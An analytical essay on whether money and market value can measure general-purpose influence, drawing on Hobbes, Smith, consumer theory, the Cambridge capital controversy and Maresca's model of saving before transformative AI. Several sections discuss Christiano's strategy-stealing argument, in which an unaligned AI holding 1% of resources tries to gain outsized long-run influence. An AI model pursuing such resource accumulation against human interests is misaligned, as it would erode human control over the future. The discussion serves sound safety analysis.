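# Money and market value as a measure of general-purpose influence

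## Why anyone would measure influence in money

General-purpose influence is the ability to bring about whatever outcomes one later decides to pursue. People commonly make a rough estimate of it in money by adding up the market value of what a person, firm or state owns. Thomas Hobbes and Adam Smith differed over how far wealth amounts to power. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the question again, and some of them suggest that humanity should secure resources first and work out later what to do with them.

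That suggestion suits anyone whose aims are unsettled. The trustees of a new foundation may have an endowment but no agreed cause, and a government may save oil revenue for citizens who are not yet born and cannot be asked what they want. Both still have to decide what to hold in the meantime (land, shares, gold, goodwill) and be able to tell whether their position is improving from year to year. A group with a fixed aim can measure its progress directly, as a vaccination campaign does by counting vaccinated children, but a group without one can only count its means, and it needs to do so in a way that does not favour some of the aims it might adopt over others.

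### Christiano's argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) works through the largest case of this kind. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals are not the ones people wanted them to have, controls the other 1%. Humans might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving things they like, but worry that the AI will turn its 1% into much more.

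Christiano bases his hope on a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each of n players chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a fixed total. The shares add up to 1, which is why she calls the game unit-sum. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the shares. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who trade places also trade shares, so no position has an advantage. Taylor proves that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure a combined expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is.

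In the proof, the large coalition divides itself into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing coalition, and any leftover members do as they please. Each group picks its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the opponents. The opponents are then in the same position as each of these groups, so all k expect equal shares, and the opponents cannot expect more than 1/k. With k = 100, the AI faces ninety-nine human groups that each do as well as it does, so it cannot expect more than its 1%.

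A minority has no such protection. Taylor describes a game in which everyone who picks the most popular action splits the whole total. A majority that agrees on one action at random can take nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess which action it chose. Even for majorities the guarantee is modest, since a commenter on the post pointed to games in which a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half. The large coalition must also know its opponents' strategy, and Taylor concedes that copying is harder in life than in the model, because the right way to gather resources depends on one's situation.

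To apply this result to the real world, Christiano needs a premise he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a similar strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. By "flexible" he means that humans can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. He thinks strategies are easiest to copy when they consist of acquiring resources. An aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

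He writes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for ways it fails, and he lists eleven. The one he takes most seriously is that people may be able to build smart AI but not align it. Others include threats that only a reckless party can make and some holders caring less than others about the long term.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, retells the argument with hedge funds. A fund with a million dollars hands $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. It then splits the rest into nine funds of $100,000 that each copy the competitor, and together they can expect to keep 90% of the money. The essay also shows that a firm can grow richer while its share of the total wealth shrinks. Two firms start with $50 each, and one doubles its money every year while the other triples it. After two years the slower firm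 has $200, but its share has fallen from a half to under a third.

The hedge-fund version measures everything in dollars, so it is clear what the 90% is a percentage of. Taylor's model likewise gives every player a share of a single quantity that adds up to 1. Christiano speaks of resources and influence without giving a unit for either, and this omission matters. Suppose the AI owns 1% of the world's wealth at market prices, all of it in computer chips, and that this amounts to a quarter of all the chips in existence. Ninety-nine human groups, each as wealthy as the AI, cannot each own a quarter of the chips, so they cannot all copy a strategy that needs that many. Equal wealth therefore does not guarantee the symmetry on which the proof depends.

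In the discussion under the post, Christiano comes close to naming money as the unit of influence. He offers "Make me money" as an example of what a person might ask of an AI, on the condition that the person stays in control of the proceeds, but he prefers a version in which the person asks for flexible influence to use as they wish. How much the two requests differ depends on what a sum of money measures.

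### Price, market value and wealth

The price of a good is the amount of money a buyer gives up for one unit of it. The market value of a thing is the price it would fetch if its owner sold it now, which people usually infer from recent sales of similar things. Wealth is the sum of everything a holder owns, each item multiplied by its current market price. For a holder with quantities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ of n goods at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

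W = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ,

where debts enter as negative quantities.

Suppose a woman owns ten acres of land worth £5,000 an acre and 200 company shares worth £50 each. Her wealth is £60,000, and the relative price of land in terms of shares, the number of shares an acre exchanges for, is 100. If every price doubles, her wealth becomes £120,000, but an acre still exchanges for 100 shares and she can't obtain anything she couldn't before. If only the price of land doubles, her wealth rises to £110,000 and each acre exchanges for 200 shares. A neighbour who also began with £60,000, all of it in shares, still has £60,000, so the two are no longer equal by this measure, even though neither has bought or sold anything.

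### Hobbes and Smith on riches and power

In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) headed *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. This is an early idea similar to general-purpose influence, because it doesn't specify which good. He counts riches, reputation, friends and good luck among the instrumental powers, which people acquire and then use to acquire more. But he counts riches as power only when "joined with liberality", because generosity brings friends and servants, while a rich man who gives nothing away attracts envy and becomes prey. On this account, wealth gives power largely through the people it wins over. Hobbes considers the greatest human power to be the combined power of many people united in a commonwealth.

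In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith cites Thomas Hobbes as saying that wealth is power, then narrows the claim. Someone who acquires a great fortune does not necessarily acquire any political power, civil or military. The fortune may give him the means of acquiring both, but possession alone conveys neither. Possession directly conveys "the power of purchasing", a command over the labour, or the produce of labour, that is in the market at the time. Smith adds that a fortune is greater or less precisely in proportion to the extent of this power.

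Smith's version is more useful for measurement because it specifies what wealth measures. Within the market at a given moment, wealth corresponds exactly to power, almost by definition. Outside the market, whether the holder can convert a fortune into an army or a parliamentary majority depends on conditions that its size doesn't reflect.

### The case for money

Within those limits, money has advantages, most of which matter especially to a group that has not decided what it wants. Smith remarks that a butcher seldom takes his beef to the baker or the brewer to trade for bread or beer. He sells it at the market and buys the bread and beer with the proceeds. Someone who does not yet know what she wants can take the money now and choose later, without having to find a seller who wants what she has.

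Prices are also largely public, so an outsider can value a portfolio without asking its owner what it is for, and can compare holders whose purposes have nothing in common. Before 2019, Christiano made the broader point that agents with many different values share certain intermediate goals, and that performance on those goals lets anyone compare how well the agents are doing. Taylor quotes this passage at the start of *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* and gives gaining money as the first example of such a goal.

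Market value also makes it possible to add up unlike things, such as acres and shares, and to total the holdings of different members of a coalition. A claim such as "humans control 99%" needs a unit that can do this across all kinds of goods, and few quantities other than money even appear to. Money also stores value. Smith observed that the price of corn could double from one year to the next, while the value of silver often stayed nearly the same for half a century. Anyone who plans to postpone a decision has reason to prefer the steadier store of value.

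### Three tests

A measure of general-purpose influence should be value-neutral, meaning that it ranks holders in the same order whatever goals they turn out to have. It should keep its meaning over time, so that a larger figure in twenty years represents more influence than a smaller figure today. It should also count everything that affects what a holder can bring about.

Perhaps no single number can be fully value-neutral. After giving money as an example, Taylor warns that power has several dimensions. Suppose that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, and that people disagree irreconcilably about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. If the panels cost the same, two buyers with equal budgets are equally wealthy, but one will have power in the green future and the other in the blue. Taylor concludes that each person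 needs at least two numbers here. An undecided buyer can still keep her relative position in both futures by copying the market. If 60% of all the panels sold absorb green light, she spends 60% of her budget on those and 40% on the blue ones.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more general result. Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by a randomly generated set of preferences over final outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether power is useful for most such goals. He finds some truth in the idea, but he also proves that no notion of power that is useful in this general way can rank all the options an agent might face, because some pairs can't be ranked without knowing what the agent wants. A money total is a single number, so any two holdings can be ranked or found equal by it. If Tarsney is right, some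 of those comparisons have no basis in power as such. His result still allows some options to be clearly ranked, and he argues that the idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Smith wrote that money is the exact measure of exchangeable value "at the same time and place only". His evidence that it fails over time was English college rents. An Elizabethan statute required colleges to reserve a third of the rent on their leases in corn, leaving two-thirds in money. By the eighteenth century, according to the jurist William Blackstone, the corn third brought in nearly double what the money part did. The money rents had lost almost three-quarters of their value in corn because silver had become cheaper, even though the coins contained nearly as much silver as before. A college that looked only at the number of pounds it received would have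 missed the loss. Relative prices also change, according to Hobbes, because a man's worth depends on the need and judgment of others. An able commander of soldiers fetches a great price when war is present or imminent and much less in peace.

The requirement to count everything came up in the comments on Christiano's post, where Wei Dai asked whether "resources" included control of strategic locations, technologies with long lead times, and reputations, and what would happen if an AI's user failed to see that one of these was valuable. Christiano answered that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful can have the AI gather the same ones. That reply works for anything a latecomer can still acquire, but Christiano himself describes a parliament with obscure rules, in which a manoeuvre can advance one set of values in a way that supporters of other values cannot copy.

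## When more wealth means more power for every goal

When everyone in a market pays the same prices, wealth at a single date is nearly value-neutral. The richer of two holders can buy anything the poorer one can and still have money left, so an observer can tell which is better placed without knowing what either wants. This is the strongest result in favour of using money to measure influence.

### Budget sets

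Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, describe a buyer who chooses quantities of n goods. A bundle x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists how much of each good she takes, with no negative amounts, and at prices p = (p₁, …, pₙ) it costs p·x = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. Her budget set consists of every bundle that costs no more than her wealth w:

B(p, w) = {x ≥ 0 : p·x ≤ w}.

Suppose a second buyer faces the same prices but has more wealth, w′. Any bundle that costs at most w also costs at most w′, so the first buyer's budget set lies inside the second's. If bread costs £2 a loaf and wine £10 a bottle, a buyer with £100 can buy 50 loaves, or 10 bottles, or 25 loaves and 5 bottles. A buyer with £120 can buy any of these and have £20 left.

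To bring goals into the picture, economists represent a goal by a utility function u, which assigns higher numbers to bundles that serve the goal better. Indirect utility is the highest value of u that the buyer can reach with her wealth:

v(p, w) = max u(x) over all x in B(p, w).

Wolitzky shows in the lecture slides *Consumer Theory* that v, the highest utility a consumer can reach, never falls as her wealth w rises. She can still afford the best bundle she could buy before, and may now be able to afford a better one. This holds for any utility function u, and so for every goal that depends on what she buys. For v to rise with every extra pound, there must also be a better bundle close to any given bundle, which means the goal can never be fully met. A collector who wants only one particular manuscript gains nothing from having more money than it costs.

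The result ranks holders of wealth by power but doesn't measure how much more power one has than another. If a goal requires a £150 machine, going from £100 to £140 doesn't help, but going from £140 to £160 lets the holder buy it. The utility of one more unit of wealth, which Levin and Milgrom call its shadow price, therefore differs from goal to goal. A coalition with 99% of the world's wealth is ahead of a rival with 1% for every goal, but it may not be able to achieve ninety-nine times as much.

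The same reasoning appears in writing on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a system choosing among policies, or plans of action, and proves that adding policies can't lower the best expected result. The proof assumes that the environment and the objective stay the same, and that the old policies keep their value and require no extra resources. It doesn't show that the system will use the new policies well. Tarsney defines one kind of power as having all the options of another position and more. He mentions money as a resource that might expand an agent's options in every direction, though he says this takes "quite a bit of idealization". He also quotes the philosopher Gallow's complaint that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, its usefulness is true by definition and uninteresting. It is nearly as trivial that a larger budget includes every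 option a smaller one does, so the argument for money depends mostly on whether its conditions hold.

### What the result assumes

Both wealth figures must be from the same date. Prices change, and new technology can make one good cheap while another stays scarce, so a larger sum at a later date may buy less of what the holder turns out to want.

Both holders must also pay the same prices. Two people with equal wealth may live in cities with very different housing costs. Comparing them fairly would require a price index, and no index suits every goal. However, a richer buyer can still afford everything a poorer one can under some departures from the textbook model. Levin and Milgrom assume that every unit of a good costs the same, but the result also holds with quantity discounts if both buyers get the same ones. It holds too when goods come only in whole units, although extra money that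 isn't enough for a car won't buy part of one.

For more wealth to mean more power, each holder must be a price-taker, someone too small to move the prices at which she trades. A holder who can move prices enough may end up worse off with extra wealth, so quantity times price is a poor guide to her influence. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) describes a market in which a trader gains by throwing away some of her property, and Wikipedia's *Throw away paradox* gives the figures. Alice starts with 20 units of a good x and Bob with 10 units of a good y. Alice trades 16 of x for 2 of y, which leaves her with 4 of x and 2 of y. Suppose both traders value the two goods equally whenever they hold equal amounts of each. If Alice throws away 10 units of x before the market opens, the goods trade one for one and she ends up with 5 of each, more of both than before. Her wealth at market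 prices halves if counted in x, from 20 to 10, but quadruples if counted in y, from 2.5 to 10.

More wealth means more power for a goal only if everything that matters to the goal is for sale. Budget sets cover only goods with a price, so if one person has more money and another has more public trust, each may be able to do things the other can't. Wolitzky's model also has no limits on supply, so a buyer can always find another unit at the going price, but no amount of money can bring back an extinct species or a demolished temple.

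Finally, holding wealth must not harm the goal. Being free to leave money unspent, as a buyer is in the model, doesn't guarantee this. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty breaks it by owning the surplus, and a family with a reputation for wealth may attract kidnappers however little it spends. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, similarly assumes that added options have positive value and that the extra trouble of choosing doesn't outweigh it. For a group that gathers resources before choosing its purposes, a more likely harm is that other people come to distrust it.

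### Budgets that cross

Suppose there are only two goods, A and B. Someone has wealth of 100 when each good costs 1, so she can buy up to 100 of A or 100 of B. Later she has 120, but A now costs 0.5 and B costs 2, so she can buy up to 240 of A or 60 of B. Her wealth has risen by a fifth, but whether she can achieve more depends on her goal.

| Goal | Wealth 100, prices (1, 1) | Wealth 120, prices (0.5, 2) |
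|---|---|---|
| As much A as possible | 100 | 240 |
| As much B as possible | 100 | 60 |
| Sets of one A and one B | 50 | 48 |
| Sets of three A and one B | 25 | about 34 |

Each budget set includes bundles that the other lacks. A goal that needs 8 units of A for every 7 of B does equally well in both positions. Goals that need a higher proportion of A do better in the second position, and goals that need a lower proportion do better in the first.

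The later budget set contains the earlier one only if she can still afford the most she could once have bought of each good on its own. Her wealth must therefore have grown by at least the same factor as the price that rose most. The price of B doubled, so she would need 200. The price of A halved, so with 50 or less she could serve no goal better than before. Between 50 and 200, she could serve some goals better and others worse. In an economy with millions of goods, some prices nearly always rise much faster than others, so this range is wide.

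Foster explains why an undecided holder can't easily find a better test. He considers someone who must rank sets of options before she knows her own preferences, such as Jill, a graduate who may turn out to prefer either teaching or civil engineering. One set is at least as good as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might come to have. If she might come to have any preference at all, one set ranks at least as high as another exactly when it contains all of the other's options. This is because some possible preference puts any missing option first, and a person with that preference would do better with the set that includes it. The same is true of budget sets even if every goal favours having more of each good, because for any bundle a holder can't afford, there is a goal that needs goods in exactly those proportions.

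Containment is the only ranking on which all goals agree. Foster points out that it also ranks the fewest pairs of any ranking on which extra options never reduce freedom. Knowing something about the possible goals allows more comparisons. In another of his examples, Kamala sometimes wants films with a lot of dancing and few fights, and sometimes the reverse. In either mood, she would rather choose between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between two films in the middle, even though neither pair contains the other. Similarly, a holder who is sure that any goal she adopts will need at least two units of A for each unit of B can say that she is better off with 120 at the later prices.

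Tarsney's proof that no ranking of this kind is complete depends on a conflict much like the one between A and B. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the other two should take the first option, which makes it certain of being content, whereas the second gives it only a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other two should take the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of success instead of 1/2. We therefore can't set aside a few odd goals by asking which option most agents would choose, unless we know how common each kind of agent is.

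Economists have proposed rankings that go further, such as ordering budget sets by volume. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, gives three axioms for this ordering. *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets* disputes some of the axioms and favours a different order.

### Selling one thing to buy another

At a single date, anyone who holds the wrong goods can sell them and buy the right ones, losing only fees and taxes. If A and B each cost 1, someone with 100 units of A, someone with 100 units of B and someone with 100 in cash all have the same budget set.

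The reply fails when she gathers wealth now and spends it after relative prices have changed. Anyone who postpones choosing goals takes that risk. Suppose four trustees each have wealth of 100 when A and B both cost 1, and each leaves their holding unchanged until A costs 0.5 and B costs 2.

| Holding during the wait | Wealth afterwards | Most A she can buy | Most B she can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
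| 100 of A | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 in cash | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 53⅓ of A and 46⅔ of B | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| 100 of B | 200 | 400 | 100 |

All four can still sell what they have, but only at the new prices. The trustee who held A and now wants B can get 25 units of B, down from 100 before the change. The trustee with the mixed holding is in the position described earlier, with 120 in place of 100. She can always afford the mixture she already owns, so any change in relative prices lets her buy more of one good and less of the other. As long as she keeps some of each, her budget sets before and after the change will cross, and she can't conclude from a rise in her wealth that she has gained for every goal.

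Someone who already knows that she wants 100 units of B, and can store them, can protect herself from later price changes by buying them today. Wolitzky quotes the economist Debreu's definition of a commodity, which partly depends on the date it will be available, so B today and B in twenty years count as different goods. If people could buy every good today for delivery at every future date, one wealth figure would measure what they could buy for the future as well as the present, and a larger figure would again mean more power for every goal. But an undecided trustee wouldn't know what to order. If she ordered A and later wanted B, she would have to sell her contract for A at whatever its price was by then.

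Good forecasts would help her. In his discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano imagines an AI that values resources using everything unaligned AIs know about which ones will be helpful. If such an AI knew the later prices for certain, it would hold only B and end up with 200, which would leave it better placed for every goal than the other three trustees. When forecasts are uncertain, the best holding depends partly on the goal, because someone who expects to want A has a reason to keep some A in case it becomes expensive.

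After prices change, the richer of two holders can still do everything the poorer one can, but the richer holder may not be the one who was richer at the start. When A and B both have a price of 1, a holder with 110 units of A is richer than a holder with 100 units of B. If the price of A then halves and the price of B doubles, the first holder has 55 and the second has 200. For the same reason, a coalition that owns 99% of the world's wealth when it decides to wait may own a smaller share when it chooses its goals, even if nobody has taken anything from it.

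## Prices record present wants, present wealth and present patience

Relative prices change when a harvest fails or an invention succeeds, when people come to want different things, and when money passes to people with different wants. The market value of a person's property therefore depends on other people's aims and on how much those people own.

### How a price is built

The arithmetic is simplest when each person spends a fixed share of her wealth on each good, whatever it costs. Write w(i) for the wealth of person i and a(i,g) for the share of it that she spends on good g. She then spends a(i,g)w(i) on that good. If the market clears, meaning that buyers take the whole supply S(g), the price times the supply equals everyone's spending added together:

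p(g) × S(g) = a(1,g)w(1) + a(2,g)w(2) + …

Each person's wants affect prices in proportion to her wealth. If two people each spend a tenth of their wealth on wine and one is a thousand times richer, the richer one adds a thousand times as much to the price of wine.

Suppose there are 100 units of A and 100 units of B, worth 100 in total. Townspeople own 80% of everything and villagers own 20%, so their wealth is 80 and 20. Townspeople spend 10% of their wealth on A and the rest on B, while villagers spend 90% on A. The townspeople therefore spend 8 on A and the villagers spend 18, for a total of 26, so a unit of A costs 0.26. If the two groups swap wealth and keep their tastes, the villagers spend 72 on A, the townspeople spend 2, and the price rises to 0.74.

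| Wealth of townspeople and villagers | Price of A | Price of B | Units of B that one A buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.85 |

A bystander owns one unit of A, too little to affect either price. The swap makes her almost three times as wealthy, although she still owns the same unit and the world contains the same goods. A neighbour with one unit of B loses almost two-thirds of his wealth. The bystander can now buy about eight times as much B as before, but no more A.

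The swap matters only because the groups want different things. If both spent half their wealth on A, its price would be 0.50 however the wealth was divided between them. The example also keeps the supply fixed, which suits land and old paintings better than bread. When bakers can make more bread at the same cost per loaf, extra demand leads mostly to more loaves, and the price soon returns to the cost of baking one. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) describes how economists in the 1870s stopped explaining prices by the difficulty of production and began explaining them by usefulness and scarcity. But even under the older explanation, the price of bread depends on other people's wants, because the baker's costs include rent and wages, which depend on what else people want from land and workers.

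### Whose wants are missing

A person with no wealth adds nothing to the sum, however badly she needs something. Animals own nothing either, so a hen's interest in having more room affects the price of cages only if someone with money cares about hens. People who will be born in 2150 can't bid yet. Their ancestors may save on their behalf, but those savings depend on how much people now alive are willing to give up, which may be much less than their descendants would have asked for.

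Prices also don't directly reflect the wants people will have later. A woman who will discover at fifty that she needs A buys things at thirty according to what she believes at thirty. Similarly, when a group has postponed choosing its goals, the wants it will eventually have carry no direct weight in the prices it uses to measure its wealth.

A price can still be a good guide to what an owner can buy today, because sellers respond to buyers who can pay. If it also reflected the wants of people with no money, it would mislead the bystander about what she could get for her unit of A.

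### The price of waiting

The same formula covers time if grain today and grain in thirty years count as different goods. Let B be grain today and A be grain in thirty years, and suppose nobody can store any. The townspeople are now the impatient group, since they spend only 10% of their wealth on later grain. When they are rich, a unit of grain today exchanges for 2.85 units in thirty years, an interest rate of about 3.5% a year. When the villagers are rich, it exchanges for only 0.35 units, and the interest rate is about −3.4%. The rate is lower because the patient people are richer, although nobody's patience has changed.

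Interest rates enter the price of everything that lasts. A buyer who can earn interest at rate r will pay only 1/(1 + r) today for a dollar due in a year, so the price of an asset with expected returns R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on is

P = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + …

At an annual discount rate of 4%, a dollar due in 200 years is worth about 0.04 cents today. At 1%, it is worth about 14 cents, roughly 350 times as much.

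Suppose a field yields a dollar a year for ever. Its owner can switch to a farming method that yields $1.01 a year for 200 years and then turns the field to desert. At a 4% discount rate, the switch raises the field's value from $25.00 to $25.24. At 1%, it lowers the value from $100 to about $87. An owner facing the 4% rate can make the switch, sell the field, buy another that will last, and keep 24 cents. But if every owner makes the switch, no lasting fields are left to buy, even though the total value of farmland at the old prices rises. A coalition that owned most of the land and judged the change only by its wealth would see an improvement.

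Wealth holders who care more than others about the distant future also gain influence over it out of proportion to their wealth. Christiano lists this as one way strategy-stealing could fail. Suppose humans have 99% of all wealth and devote a tenth of it to long-run aims, while an unaligned AI has 1% and devotes all of it. Humans then spend 9.9% of all wealth on long-run aims and the AI spends 1%, so the AI provides about 9% of long-run spending. If humans instead devote a hundredth of their wealth, the AI provides slightly more than half.

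Christiano answers by counting only the part of each holder's preferences that concerns the long term. The AI then begins with a larger share than its wealth suggests, but he regards this as a one-time advantage, after which humans can copy its strategies as before. Wei Dai found this too glib, because if people would wish, on reflection, that they had given the long term much more weight, a single loss of this kind could deprive them of much of what the future might have contained. Both agree that people who control 99% of the world's wealth can have far less than 99% of the influence over the long run, but they disagree about how much harm this does.

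### Saving before transformative AI

Interest rates also depend on what people expect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which households expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth and also replaces human workers. His starting point is the standard growth model, in which the interest rate of a steadily growing economy satisfies

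1 + r = (1 + g)^η / β.

Here g is the growth rate of productivity, β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. With Maresca's figures (g = 1.8%, η = 1 and β = 0.99), r is about 2.8%. If people were less patient, with β = 0.97, r would be about 4.9%.

In Maresca's model, each household decides every year how much to consume, hold as capital and lend, without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, productivity growth jumps to 30% a year, AI takes over all human labour, and the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is its capital and K is the average household's capital. If λ is 0, all households get equal shares. A household with 10% more capital than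 average gets 10% more AI labour than an average household if λ is 1, and about 46% more if λ is 4. Maresca took the yearly probabilities of arrival from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
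| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

These are the rates in the first year after households form their expectations. When λ is above 0, owning capital brings a household a share of future AI labour as well as the ordinary return. Lending money doesn't bring that share, so lenders ask for more interest to make up for it. Households build up so much capital that its ordinary return falls, yet interest rates stay high. They begin by saving around 80% of what the economy produces when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 they consume more than it produces for the first five to twelve years, because they expect to be much richer later.

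Maresca admits that the savings figures are extreme and expects obstacles outside the model to reduce them. He also gives every household the same wealth and beliefs, so all save equally and none increases its share. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to save less. That conclusion assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed and that saving can't affect when AI arrives. If savings pay for data centres that bring AI sooner or provide more of it, the extra saving isn't wasted.

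The interest rates are calculated from these assumptions, not observed in a market, but they show how much measured wealth can depend on beliefs about who will own things later. With Cotra's probabilities, a safe claim to a dollar in thirty years is worth about 12 cents if people expect AI labour to be shared equally, and about 3 cents if they expect it to be shared in proportion to wealth. If expectations shifted from the first to the second, a trustee holding such claims would lose three-quarters of her measured wealth, although each claim would still pay a dollar on the same day.

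### Counting capital instead of money

An undecided holder might try to avoid these problems by counting her machines, buildings and stocks of goods as an amount of capital. This would help only if the amount, like a weight in tonnes, stayed the same whatever people wanted and whoever was rich. Maresca can speak of a household's share of the capital because his model contains only one kind of capital. Real households own ships, farms and computer chips, and adding these together requires deciding how many ships equal a farm.

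From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, economists argued over whether different capital goods can be added up into a single quantity of capital. The critics were mostly connected with Cambridge in England, and the defenders with MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cohen and Harcourt quote the English economist Joan Robinson, who complained that students learn to write output as a function of labour and capital (K), and that their teachers hurry them on before they can ask "in what units K is measured". Different kinds of capital goods have no common physical unit, so an economist must add up their values. She can value a machine by what it cost to make or by what it will earn. Those costs and earnings are spread over different dates, so either method requires an interest rate. But the theory Robinson was attacking used the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate.

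Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, illustrated the problem with two ways of making champagne from free grapes, labour and time. In the brandy method, 7 units of labour make brandy, which turns into champagne two periods later. In the wine method, 2 units of labour make grape juice three periods before the champagne is ready, and another 6 units shake the wine one period before. With interest at rate r on the wages paid in advance, the costs in units of labour are

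brandy method: 7(1 + r)²

wine method: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r).

García Iborra (2021), in *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching*, gives the costs at several interest rates.

| Interest rate per period | Brandy method | Wine method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Brandy |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | Brandy |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Wine |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
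| 125% | 35.44 | 36.28 | Brandy |

Setting the two costs equal, writing x for 1 + r and dividing by x gives 2x² − 7x + 6 = 0. The solutions are x = 1.5 and x = 2, or interest rates of 50% and 100% per period. Below 50%, the brandy method is cheaper because it uses less labour. Between 50% and 100%, the wine method is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and bears little interest. Above 100%, three periods of compound interest on the early 2 units make the wine method more expensive again. Economists call this return to brandy reswitching. If a period lasts ten years, the two rates amount to about 4.1% and 7.2% a year. García Iborra also cites the economist Roger Garrison, who showed that examples with more realistic rates are easy to construct.

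If cheaper borrowing always led producers to use more capital, the method they chose at the lower interest rate would be the one that used more. By that test, the change at 50% implies that brandy uses more capital than wine, but the change at 100% implies that it uses less, though neither method has physically changed. Samuelson concluded, in a passage García Iborra quotes, that there is often "no unambiguous way of characterizing different processes" as more or less capital-intensive.

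Valuing a single cellar raises the same problem. A firm that uses the brandy method and starts one batch every period always has two unfinished batches, one just begun and the other a period old. Together they are worth 7 + 7(1 + r) units of labour. At zero interest the cellar is worth 14 units of labour, or 2 bottles of champagne, since a bottle is worth 7. At 100% interest it is worth 21 units of labour but only three-quarters of a bottle, since a bottle is now worth 28. The higher interest rate therefore raises the cellar's value in labour while lowering its value in champagne. It also shifts income from workers to owners, since workers receive the whole value of each bottle at zero interest but only a quarter of it at 100%. To value the cellar, an accountant must know how society divides its income between wages and interest, as well as what the cellar contains.

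By 1966 Samuelson had accepted that the simple theory's conclusions "cannot be universally valid", as Cohen and Harcourt report. His colleague Robert Solow continued to defend models with a single kind of capital, arguing that they capture the essential features of economic growth. Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura (2024), in *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital*, find that most mainstream macroeconomics still uses such models. They think the best explanation is an unspoken view that a theory needs only to be useful, whether or not its concepts make sense, and consider that a weak defence. Other theorists, including Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn, treated every capital good as a separate item. This avoids the problem of adding different goods together, but it gives an undecided holder a long list instead of a total.

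García Iborra replies on behalf of the Austrian school of economics, which had measured the length of production by the average time that labour is tied up in it. This average is 2 periods for the brandy method and 1.5 for the wine method, whatever the interest rate. Austrian theory predicts that lower interest rates lead to longer production, so the return to brandy at interest rates above 100% contradicts it. He proposes measuring modified duration instead, the percentage by which a method's cost changes when the interest rate moves by one percentage point. For whichever method is cheaper, modified duration falls steadily as interest rises, from 2.00 at zero to 0.80 at 150%. This restores the pattern that Austrian theory predicts, but modified duration can't serve as a physical quantity of capital because it depends on the interest rate. For the brandy method alone, it is 2.00 at zero interest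 and 1.00 at 100%. García Iborra accepts this, and argues that a measure that leaves out the interest rate ignores the value of time.

The controversy matters less to a trustee than to a theorist, because the trustee isn't trying to explain interest rates. On any given day she can take the current rate from the market and use it to compare a cellar with a field. But she can't say that she has kept her amount of capital intact over twenty years unless she also says which goods she means or which prices she is using.

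### Traders who look ahead

Prices also contain much information that no single holder could gather. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, points out that knowledge of what is scarce, and of who could use it, is scattered among millions of people. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compares the price system to "a system of telecommunications" that lets producers adjust to distant events by watching a few numbers. He concedes that the adjustments are probably never perfect, but thinks it remarkable that people move in the right direction at all.

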